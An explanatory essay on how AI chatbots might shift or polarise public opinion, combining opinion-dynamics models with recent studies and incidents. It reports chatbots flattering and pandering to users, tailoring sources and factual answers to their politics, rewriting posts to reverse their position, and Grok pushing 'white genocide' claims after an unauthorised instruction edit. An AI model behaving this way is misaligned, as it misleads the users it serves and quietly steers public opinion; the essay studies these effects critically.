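In this model, a chatbot could still affect its users, but only if they assign it to a party, because the model adds up only the choices of friends and opponents. Each user then counts it as one neighbour among many, regardless of how many other people use it. Suppose someone has six friends and four opponents who all make the popular choice, and each friend counts 2 and each opponent −1. The total is 8. Adding a chatbot on the opposing side that also makes the popular choice lowers the total to 7, and the person still makes that choice. A partisan chatbot therefore changes the choices only of people who were already close to switching, unless they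 give it much more weight than a friend.

Users sometimes have reason to associate a chatbot with one side. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's positions when people asked what it thought about controversial subjects (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI then changed Grok's instructions. The episode doesn't show whether anyone moved away from an opinion because Grok held it.

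### One edit for all users

In the voter model, people reconsider their opinions one at a time. Many other models update everyone at once, and Shirzadi and colleagues note that this choice can significantly affect the outcome. But even when everyone updates at once, each person still reacts to their own neighbours. A chatbot's answers to different users change together because a single edit to the chatbot changes them all.

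On 14 May 2025 someone altered Grok's instructions on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The change bypassed the company's review of such edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Grok began telling users about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, including some who had asked about baseball. It stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The July update that led to the antisemitic posts was active for 16 hours.

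A change to a chatbot can reach all its users at once without pushing them in the same direction. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update affected the model's general tendency to agree rather than a particular opinion, so two users who disagreed with each other could both have found ChatGPT more agreeable that weekend.

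This kind of change matters most for results about how many people it takes to overturn an agreement. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority had to make up about a quarter of the group to change the agreed name. Outside a laboratory, someone would have to recruit all those people. But if a quarter of the exchanges in which people settle on a word were with one chatbot, a single edit to that chatbot could have the same effect. The experiment's model would treat the two cases alike, because the people in it remember which names worked recently but not who used them.

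A company can also undo an edit suddenly. In the illustration with one chatbot, suppose that everyone has settled at 0, β is 0.1, and a round takes a day. If the chatbot switches to 1 for three days and then back to 0, the average opinion rises to 0.27, then falls to 0.03 within three weeks of the reversal. Reliance on one source makes an agreement easy to disturb, but it also lets the agreement recover once the company undoes the edit. An edit that nobody notices would keep pulling people towards the new view.

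### When the wording matters

DeGroot averaging gives each link a fixed weight, regardless of the message. This is implausible for a chatbot, because the same system can give a bare verdict or a page of arguments. Dhayalkar (2026) tested the assumption in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, using language models that receive one another's opinions. The study had no human participants, so it covers how these models respond, not how people respond to them.

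Dhayalkar tested eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots, on 45 statements that were true, false or unsettled. One false statement was that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each test began with a chat history in which the model had already stated how probable a statement was. A simulated user then reported another agent's estimate in a neutral, assertive, hedged or verbose style, and Dhayalkar measured the model's new estimate. There were 73,080 measurements, including controls that mentioned no other agent.

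If the models averaged opinions, each new estimate would lie between the agent's previous estimate and the other agent's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of new estimates fell outside that range. Drift could explain some of these, since models' estimates also shift when they receive no message, but 4% to 38% of new estimates fell outside the range in the direction opposite to the drift. When the two estimates clearly differed, 5% to 24% of responses moved away from the other agent's view. Equal averaging would also keep the average of two agents constant as they influenced each other, but it changed. For most models, the wording of a message affected how much influence it had.

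Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on four kinds of network, including a star. Changing the network moved a group's final estimate for false statements by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82. For populations of 10,000, Dhayalkar replaced the agents with a formula fitted to the earlier measurements. With one 3-billion-parameter model, the average final estimate was 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged. With four of the eight models, populations mostly ended up believing false statements.

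Stubborn agents also moved the average less than the theory predicts. When 10% of agents held fast to an estimate of 0.95, the final average moved by no more than 0.15. If each agent had simply averaged estimates, giving its own half the weight, the population would have moved almost four fifths of the way to 0.95 in the simulation's 30 rounds. The stubborn agents mainly prevented agreement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

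The paper's title goes further than its evidence. In classical averaging, the measure of connectivity that Dhayalkar used predicts how fast a population agrees, so it unsurprisingly predicts little about where opinions end up. The simulations varied the average starting opinion and the number of stubborn agents, but they didn't give the best-connected agents a distinct view, so they can't show whether a hub could steer the rest. The paper has better evidence that a language model's own drift and the wording of messages can outweigh the starting opinions that the classical models rely on.

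### Waiting for a question

In the models, people hear from their neighbours about the issue in every round, whether or not they want to. A chatbot usually speaks when someone asks, and on the subject they raise. Someone who uses one every day, but only for recipes and spreadsheets, gives it no weight in forming their views on immigration. One exception was when Grok brought up South Africa to people who had asked about baseball, which xAI treated as a fault. A more ordinary exception is Grok's public replies on X, which other users can come across without having asked anything.

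So β depends on the subject and the person, and it may be small even for a chatbot with a huge number of users. If someone asks about a political issue in one round out of twenty and gives the answer a weight of 0.2, their average β is 0.01. If everyone in the illustration did this, a single chatbot would still bring everyone to its position, but about ten times more slowly than at β = 0.1. Two opposed chatbots would leave the groups' opinions about 0.02 apart at h = 0.8 and 0.09 apart at h = 0.95.

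The same point weakens the comparison with the advertising in Rossman and Fisher's model, which can persuade people who never looked for it. A chatbot is most like such advertising on questions that many people ask it, and the people who ask them may also have the least settled views.

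## Models that put an AI system into the network

The chatbots in the two-group illustration had fixed opinions. In three papers from 2026, the AI system instead predicts what each user thinks, averages what the population believes, or rewrites what people say to one another. The papers extend DeGroot averaging or the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and in all three, people's opinions end up closer together. The effect on the average opinion differs between papers because the AI system's message has a different source in each.

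The equations below use the same symbols as before, including λ for a person's susceptibility to other people and β for the weight that person gives the AI system.

### Predicting what each user thinks

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that recommends videos or articles to fit what it predicts each user believes. Each round has three steps:

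1. The platform shows person i content that matches its prediction fᵢ. The person starts the round at vᵢ = (1 − β)uᵢ + βfᵢ, somewhere between their first opinion and the prediction.
2. People talk. Each repeatedly moves to λ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sⱼ + (1 − λ)vᵢ, which is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with vᵢ in place of the first opinion.
3. The platform observes everyone's new opinion and retrains. In the main case it predicts perfectly, so the next fᵢ is exactly the opinion it has just observed.

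In the Friedkin–Johnsen example, Ana and Ben start at 0 and 1, have λ = 0.5, and end at 1/3 and 2/3 without a platform. If the platform predicts exactly those final opinions and β = 0.5, Ana starts the next round at 1/6, halfway between her first opinion and the prediction, and Ben starts at 5/6. After talking, they are at about 0.39 and 0.61, and over further rounds they settle at 0.4 and 0.6. With β = 0.9, they settle at about 0.48 and 0.52.

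The platform reflects only Ana's own latest opinion and never tells her what Ben thinks. But Ben has already influenced that opinion, so each prediction carries some of his influence into the next round. A platform that kept predicting her first opinion would leave the two of them as far apart as before.

Wu and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same number of links and the same susceptibilities, a larger β reduces disagreement without changing the average opinion. As β approaches 1, any connected population approaches consensus, as long as everyone is at least somewhat open to other people. The equations also imply that if everyone is equally open, hubs have the same influence on that consensus as they do under DeGroot averaging.

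Disagreement shrinks in this model because people let a record of their latest opinion replace their first one, and β measures how far they do so. The accuracy of the predictions matters less. A diary in which Ana recorded her latest opinion would have the same effect if she trusted it as much as she trusts the platform. A small β has little effect. For example, if there are two equally large groups whose members have 95% of their contacts in their own group, and λ is again 0.5, 91% of the original gap between the groups remains permanently without a platform. With one, 90% remains at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0.9.

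### Links between people who never meet

A real platform doesn't know everyone's opinion, so it guesses some people's opinions from other people's. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and then buys a laptop. Another shopper who looks at the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

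In the model, the platform observes one part of the network and predicts that everybody else holds the average opinion of that part. Suppose it observes Ana and Ben but not Carl, who has never met them and listens to no other people. Carl's first opinion is 0 and his β is 0.5. Ana's first opinion is 0 and Ben's is 1, so the platform predicts 0.5 for Carl, and he ends at 0.25. If Ana's first opinion had been 1, Carl would have ended at 0.5. Ana therefore influences Carl through the platform's prediction. Unlike the result about perfect prediction, this one requires a platform, because a diary kept by Carl would not contain Ana's opinion.

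The same loop can amplify deliberate steering. Wu and colleagues consider a platform that predicts accurately for everyone except one person, to whom it always shows the same position. They prove that the effect on the rest of the population grows with the weight others give the platform.

How much it grows depends heavily on whether people keep any attachment to their first opinions. Suppose a million people all know one another and start at 0, λ is 0.5, and the platform pulls one person's starting opinion to 1 in every round. If nobody else listens to the platform, the average opinion rises by one millionth. If everyone else has β = 0.9, it rises by about 5.5 millionths, which is still negligible. But if all the others except one have β = 1, only that one person and the steered person remain attached to a starting opinion, and nearly everyone settles halfway between the two, at 0.5. Theorems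 about the limit β = 1 are therefore a poor guide to what happens when β is just below 1.

Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on a network of 1,789 Yelp users, using their ratings of one restaurant as the starting opinions. With β = 1, disagreement almost vanished under four prediction methods, including two that estimated opinions from user profiles. The network and ratings were real, but the researchers chose the susceptibilities, so the simulation doesn't show how strongly real users respond.

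The model allows only one platform and a fixed network. People always move towards a prediction, and in the main case the platform never exaggerates what they think. The ELLIS account lists competing platforms as a question for future work.

### Averaging what the population believes

A platform that reflects each user back gives everyone a different message. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, instead study an AI system that gives everyone the same answer and learns it from the population. They call it an aggregator, and add it to DeGroot averaging:

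sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) + β a(t)

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ(t)

The aggregator's answer is a(t), and wⱼ is the weight of person j's opinion in its training data. These weights add up to 1 and may be unequal because some people write more online or because the developer adjusts them. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the answer changes. The answer follows current opinion closely when ρ is near 0 and barely moves with each update when ρ is near 1. The aggregator's first answer is the weighted average of people's first opinions.

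By design, everyone in this model ends up agreeing, because the rule is still DeGroot averaging and the aggregator, unlike a stubborn agent, moves with the population. Adding more aggregators wouldn't prevent consensus as long as they all kept learning from this population. The model therefore can't show a population splitting up. Acemoglu and colleagues use it to ask whether the consensus is accurate.

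Each person's first opinion is the truth plus an independent error, as in Golub and Jackson's test, so the best possible consensus is the plain average of the first opinions. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the actual consensus. An aggregator helps if it makes the gap smaller than it would be without AI.

Most of the results concern a majority and a minority whose members mainly talk to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, so it deserves two thirds of the influence. If a link within a group is five times as likely as a link between groups, majority members give 91% of their weight to their own group and minority members give 71% to theirs. The majority ends up with 76% of the influence on the consensus.

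The entries below show the majority's share of influence, calculated from the formulas by Acemoglu and colleagues with β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The ideal share is always 0.67.

| How many times likelier links are within groups | No AI | 90% of training weight on the majority | 70% of training weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

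Training mainly on the majority makes the consensus less accurate in every row, and the loss of accuracy grows with segregation. The paper proves this for any training weight on the majority above r²/(r² + 1), where r is the majority's size divided by the minority's, assuming that both groups rely on the AI equally. For a majority twice the size of the minority, the threshold is 80%.

Giving extra weight to the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. When the groups mix freely, there is almost nothing to correct, so the extra weight introduces an error. When the groups barely talk to each other, the majority can do little to counterbalance the aggregator, and the minority comes to dominate the consensus.

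### Why a slow aggregator is safer

Developers don't know exactly how segregated a society is or which group will rely on their system more. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would improve on having no AI across a whole range of societies. They prove that a range of weights does so if ρ is above a threshold, meaning that updating is slow. When updating is fast enough to put ρ below the threshold, essentially no weights do (the set that does has measure zero). The theorem applies to quite segregated societies. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within groups must be more than four times as likely as links between them, and the range must include societies where they are more than 40 times as likely.

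For example, suppose links within groups are five times as likely as links between groups, and the training weights match the sizes of the groups, which seems the fair choice. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), the majority's influence is 0.79 if the minority gives the AI half its weight and the majority gives it 1%, which is worse than the 0.76 without AI. If the majority gives the AI half its weight and the minority gives it 1%, the majority's influence is 0.65. With slow updating (ρ = 0.99), the figures are 0.68 and 0.67, so it hardly matters which group relies more on the AI.

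A slow aggregator does well because it mostly repeats its first answer, which comes from opinions that people formed independently. A fast one keeps learning from opinions that the majority and the aggregator itself have already shaped. This feedback resembles model collapse, in which AI systems deteriorate as they train on AI-generated material.

But the advantage depends on the first answer staying relevant, which it always does in the model because nobody learns anything new about the world after the start. On a question whose answer changes, such as how dangerous a new virus is, a slow aggregator would keep drawing people back to an outdated answer. The threshold is a much weaker argument for updating slowly in general than it is against training on opinions that an AI system has recently influenced, where it is a good one.

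### One aggregator or several

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with several local ones, such as local newspapers or specialised AI models. Two groups each have first-hand information about only one of two topics. People start at 0 on the topic they know nothing about, which dilutes the other group's information. Each local aggregator learns about one topic from the group that knows it, and that group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does.

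They prove that local aggregators improve the consensus on both topics compared with no AI, and that replacing them with a single global aggregator worsens the consensus on at least one topic. On a scale where a perfect consensus scores 1, the society from the previous example scores 0.76 on the majority's topic and 0.24 on the minority's without AI. With local aggregators, the scores rise to 0.86 and 0.51 if ρ is 0.5 and each group gives 0.2 of its weight to its own aggregator and 0.1 to the other. With a global aggregator, the two scores always add up to 1, so any gain on one topic is a loss on the other.

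This comparison relies on a narrow definition of "global". The global aggregator must use the same training weights for every topic, so a group gets as much weight on a topic it knows little about as on one it knows well. A single large language model that gave more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on crops would behave more like a set of local aggregators. The theorem therefore supports choosing sources by topic, but it doesn't show that many small systems are better than one large one.

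### Rewriting what people say to each other

An aggregator can directly influence only the people who consult it. AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system writes, edits, summarises or explains messages between people, can also influence people who never use the AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI edits change the opinions people express, then models the effect on a network.

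Nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) received human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The models were instructed to improve people's posts or turn their arguments into posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

The edits shifted opinions in largely the same directions across the five model families. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion and concern about climate change, and less favourable to atheism. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, because few users would publish them, but these reversals followed the same pattern. Depending on the model, 17% to 61% of posts against feminism came out in favour of it, while no more than about 4% of posts in favour came out against. GPT-5.6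 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed 19% of the posts against feminism and 1% of those in favour. A Ministral model turned one post with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax into an appeal for climate action.

A model's stated opinion only partly predicts how it edits. The correlation across models and topics was 0.41, and on atheism, models spoke well of it but edited posts against it. Tests that only ask a chatbot for its opinion can therefore miss how it changes other people's writing. *IssueBench* (2025), which tests models with millions of realistic writing requests, also found consistent biases on many political issues.

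The main weakness of the measurements is that the classifiers used to score the texts might rate polished, upbeat prose as supportive whatever it argues. The researchers partly addressed this by telling Gemma to hold political views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The scores moved in the expected directions, so they capture more than style, though a constant error could remain. The study also had no human users, who might reject edits that change their meaning.

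### How a small edit grows

To model the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues modified the Friedkin–Johnsen model so that people respond to their neighbours' opinions only after the AI has changed them:

sᵢ(t+1) = λ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ f(sⱼ(t)) + (1 − λ) uᵢ

f(s) = m s + (1 − m) ν

Here ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every message, and m is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. The one-off bias is the average change when the AI edits everybody's first opinion once, which is (1 − m) × (ν − average first opinion). If everyone has the same susceptibility and the same total influence on others, the average opinion eventually shifts by

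λ / (1 − mλ) × one-off bias

Suppose people give a weight of 0.3 to their first opinion, so that λ = 0.7, and m is 0.8. The factor is then 0.7/(1 − 0.56), or about 1.6. If the average first opinion is 0.4 and the AI pulls towards 1, one edit moves the average message by 0.12, to 0.52. The average opinion eventually rises by 0.19, to 0.59, which moves the population from leaning against the proposal to leaning towards it.

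The bias grows because the AI edits opinions that its earlier edits have already shifted. After the first round, readers have moved only 0.08, since they remain partly attached to their first opinions. But they write their next posts from that new position, and the AI pulls those posts further. Stronger attachment can make the final shift smaller than the one-off bias. If people give half their weight to their first opinion, the final shift is 0.83 times the one-off bias.

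Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI in this model to an invisible neighbour who never changes opinion. In the example, everyone gives this neighbour a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the result is the same as if everyone consulted a stubborn chatbot with β = 0.14. Here, however, people give the AI this weight by reading their friends' posts, without having to ask it anything.

The formula assumes that all users have equal total influence, which rules out influential hubs. The simulations included hubs because they used a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million links. Randomly chosen users had Gemma edit all their posts, with changes modelled on its actual edits. When 60% of users did this, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was nearly balanced and Gemma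 favoured the minority.

The 8.9 figure is the highest value across many settings, not a typical one. It is also a ratio, so it can be large because the one-off bias is small. The researchers made up the users' initial opinions and assigned them at random, so friends were no more likely than strangers to agree at the start. The simulations support the claim that a network can amplify a consistent editing bias, but they don't estimate how large that amplification is on Twitter. They also didn't test whether edits to a hub's posts matter more than edits to anyone else's.

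### One line in Grok's instructions

An AI system can also act as an intermediary between people by explaining one person's post to another. On X, Grok does this through a feature called "Explain this post". Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature using the instructions that X had made public. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion five times each, with three claims per explanation. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify which side, if either, each of the 1,170 claims supported.

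Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval: 9 to 38 points).

The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. The bias came mainly from the third, which told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views.) Including it raised the support gap by 20 points. Without it, there was no statistically significant bias. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a reader would have had little reason to expect this effect.

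The audit covers only one topic, the posts date from 2016, and another language model did the judging. It measured what Grok wrote, not whether readers changed their minds. But the comparison between guidelines is good evidence about the cause, because the posts and the model stayed the same. The comparison also shows that biases shared across model families are not inevitable. Language models tended to favour abortion rights when editing posts, but Grok's explanations leaned against them because of one line in its guidelines, which X could change for everyone at once.

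### What would have to change for people to divide

The three models differ in how the AI system affects the average opinion. When prediction is perfect in Wu and colleagues' model, the average stays where it was in the simplest networks, because each user's message comes from that user. The aggregator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model shifts the average by changing how much each group's initial opinions count. The editor in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model pulls the average towards a position that may be unrelated to people's initial opinions.

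Disagreement behaves much the same way in all of these models. People move only towards the opinions they hear, and the AI either passes opinions on unchanged or draws them together. Because the models leave out most of what might divide people, they can't show whether AI systems unite or divide them.

Repulsion and bounded confidence are both missing, and either can keep groups apart. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention a model by Li and co-authors that adds AI systems with fixed opinions to the Hegselmann–Krause version of bounded confidence. Platforms can also change who hears whom. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) mentions earlier models with algorithmic filtering. It also mentions models that include homophily and people's tendency to side with their friends' friends, in which greater connectivity suddenly triggers polarisation.

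An AI system could also divide people by exaggerating their opinions. Suppose Wu and colleagues' platform predicted opinions further from the middle than the ones it observed. It would have to triple Ana and Ben's distance from the middle in its predictions before it left them further apart than they would be without it. But for the two groups with 95% of their contacts on their own side, exaggerating that distance by just over 10% would be enough, because the groups do so little to pull each other toward the middle.

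An editor that made both sides sound more extreme would have a similar effect. If two such groups start at 0.3 and 0.7 and λ is 0.7, they end up 0.32 apart without AI, 0.24 apart if the editor moves every message 20% closer to the middle, and 0.49 apart if it moves every message 20% further from the middle. A sycophantic chatbot could exaggerate views in this way if it makes its users more certain as well as agreeing with them. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models people who talk both to such an AI and to one another, and describes how repeated agreement can strengthen their confidence in a wrong belief.

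Finally, different groups could use different AI systems, as with the opposed chatbots in the two-group illustration. If those systems explain posts, they could divide even groups that begin in complete agreement. Suppose both groups start at 0.5, with m = 0.8 and λ = 0.7 as before. If one group's AI pulls towards 1 and the other's towards 0, the groups end up at about 0.64 and 0.36.

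## Do chatbots tell everyone the same thing?

In the models, a single source that everyone consults draws people together, opposed sources with separate audiences keep them apart, and a source that reflects each user's latest view mostly leaves disagreement as it was. Two studies from March 2026 reached different conclusions about which kind of source chatbots resemble. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times concluded that chatbots nudge people towards moderate, expert-aligned views. Four researchers at Vanderbilt University concluded that chatbots adjust their answers to the user's politics. Both studies used simulated users, so they show what chatbots write but not how people react to it.

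### A pull towards the centre

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argues that the printing press and TikTok amplified radical voices, while radio and television favoured elites and experts. He expects chatbots to work more like radio and television. According to the Language Log post *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), his data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American adults.

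A hostile review in UnHerd (2026) describes Burn-Murdoch's method. He had language models act as users, gave half of them political views based on the survey, and had them all discuss political subjects with the leading chatbots. He then estimated each user's new position as a weighted average of the old position (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) quotes his results. On average, Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them about as strongly towards the centre-left. Each chatbot therefore moved most people in its own direction, but moved the most extreme people on its own side back towards the middle. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as the claim that vaccines are linked to autism. Such theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general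 population.

Suppose opinions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a chatbot's answers to everyone sit at −0.3. Under the 80/20 rule, someone at −0.9 moves to −0.78 and someone at 0.9 moves to 0.66. The distance between them falls by a fifth, from 1.8 to 1.44.

This is one round of DeGroot averaging with β = 0.2, and its assumptions determine much of the conclusion. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the gaps between people's opinions shrink by exactly a fifth, and if it mirrors each user perfectly, they stay the same. Two people can move apart only if the chatbot's answers to them differ by more than their own opinions do. The analysis is therefore useful evidence about the positions chatbots take, but it assumes that people move towards those positions.

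### How much the criticism matters

UnHerd objects that the 20% figure comes from experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade, and that one language model's response to another is a poor guide to how people respond. Both objections are sound. The first affects the size of the result more than its direction, since a weight of 2% would still bring people 2% closer together. The second is more serious, because people might ignore the chatbot or react against it.

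UnHerd also accuses Burn-Murdoch of completely ignoring sycophancy, but this charge is probably too strong. By UnHerd's own account, only half of the simulated users had assigned views, and comparing the two halves is a natural way to check whether chatbots adapt to users' beliefs. That comparison could still miss subtler adaptation, such as a chatbot choosing different facts for different users.

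*Will AI Revive the Centre?* concludes, after its author's exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, that the survey data exaggerated the differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the "far left" end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the movement away from the extremes was away from fairly ordinary party positions.

The same author asks why opinions still had two peaks after the nudges instead of one in the middle. The averaging rule explains most of this, because if everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the same point, the two peaks move closer together but stay separate. Grok also leaned differently from the other chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's results, so they did not all push opinions towards the same point.

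Danish research suggests that many chatbots lean the same way politically. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini but not Grok, on statements from questionnaires for election candidates. All the models came out at the centre or to the left of it, the University of Copenhagen reported in *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). This fits the shared biases that Tsirtsis and colleagues found when models from different families edited people's posts.

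Brandl and colleagues also created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some chatbots never recommended the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties, as a first choice. The three parties span the political spectrum, so the recommendations probably depended partly on the voter, but they reduced a wide range of views to a few options.

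### Different answers for different users

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), the Vanderbilt study, directly tested whether chatbots adapt to their users. The researchers had a DeepSeek model play five users, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each user could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and with Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, but never stated their ideology. They ended a conversation with one code word to signal that they had convinced the chatbot, and with another to signal that they had given up.

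*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users. Grok made 95% of its suggestions for outlets that the ratings company AllSides places on the right to the two conservative users, and 81% of its suggestions for outlets on the left to the two liberal users. Restaurant recommendations varied too. The progressive user received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations for health-food restaurants, compared with the 20% expected if it had treated the five users equally.

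Answers to factual questions varied less. After the conversations, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. It gave the right-wing activist a clear no about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and the liberals. In its other answers, it typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence.

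ChatGPT hardly adapted its answers on vaccines and the climate to the user. It denied that vaccines do more harm than good almost every time, and blamed global warming on human activity whoever was asking. Grok varied a little more. When Bisbee and colleagues asked Grok for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, its average confidence that the 2020 election was secure depended on the user but stayed at around 80 or higher. For human-caused warming and for vaccines not causing autism, the averages were above 90 for every user.

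The high rates of agreement are therefore easy to misread. The conservative users argued that questioning elections is legitimate, and the liberal users argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. Both statements can be true, so a chatbot could agree with both groups without contradicting itself. The two groups would still form different impressions, because each would have heard mainly about the part of the subject that suited them.

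The simulated users also judged for themselves whether they had won, and they expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. Bisbee and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound. GPT-4o was already an old model when they tested it, and later models may adapt more or less than it did.

The researchers also analysed 7,674 real political chats with earlier versions of ChatGPT, leaving out those in which users had asked for one side's view. They scored the wording of both the user and ChatGPT from −1 to 1, using 60 pairs of terms such as "undocumented worker" (liberal) and "illegal immigrant" (conservative). When a user's score was 1 point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. This figure would be 0 if ChatGPT's wording had the same slant for everyone, and 1 if it fully matched each user's slant.

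ChatGPT's wording was therefore closer to being the same for everyone than to matching each user's. If its opinions varied with the user's to the same degree, Burn-Murdoch's rule would shrink the gap between two people by about 14% instead of 20%. But vocabulary is only a rough guide to opinion. Most of these chats were also short, which gave ChatGPT little to adapt to, and Bisbee and colleagues regard this result as a lower bound.

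### When agreement hardens opinions

Even if a chatbot's answers are more moderate than its users' opinions, people may respond badly to hearing that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) examined this for personal conflicts. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the human consensus was that they had, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

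In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants more convinced that they were right in a conflict with another person and less willing to repair it. Participants still trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. An earlier version of the paper (2025) suggests that the harm arose partly because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

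These experiments weren't about politics, and they don't show whether people would have been better off without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the experiments compared an AI told to be sycophantic with one told not to be. A difference between the two could mean that the sycophantic AI made people more stubborn, that the other made them more conciliatory, or both.

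Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot instructed either to validate or to question their views. In the first two experiments, some participants talked to a chatbot with no such instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

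The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Burn-Murdoch's averaging rule can't reproduce this result, because under that rule a chatbot that agrees with a user doesn't change the user's opinion. But real people can become more extreme when a chatbot gives them new reasons for what they already believe.

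Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a company could build a chatbot that makes its users more extreme, but they don't show that ordinary chatbots do.

### Why an agreeable chatbot can bring people closer

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment best explains how chatbots can be both sycophantic and moderating. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in stocks. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away, talked for a few minutes to a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or talked to a version instructed to make them confident in their leaning.

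The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people's decisions closer together. Without a chat, people with opposite leanings ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. With a chat, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was statistically significant in only 10. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that chatting would push people apart.

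With the more sycophantic version, which drew 77% of its arguments from the user's side, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have often overlooked the arguments against their own leaning, so even a minority of opposing arguments can have a large effect. Suppose Ana knows three reasons to support a policy and one to oppose it, so 75% of her reasons are in favour. A chatbot gives her three reasons in favour and two against. If all five are new to her, the share in favour falls to 67%, or six out of nine. If she already knew the three in favour, it falls to 50%. Ben starts with the opposite mix and hears three reasons against and two in favour, so he also moves towards the middle. The two end up closer together even though each heard mostly reasons for their own side.

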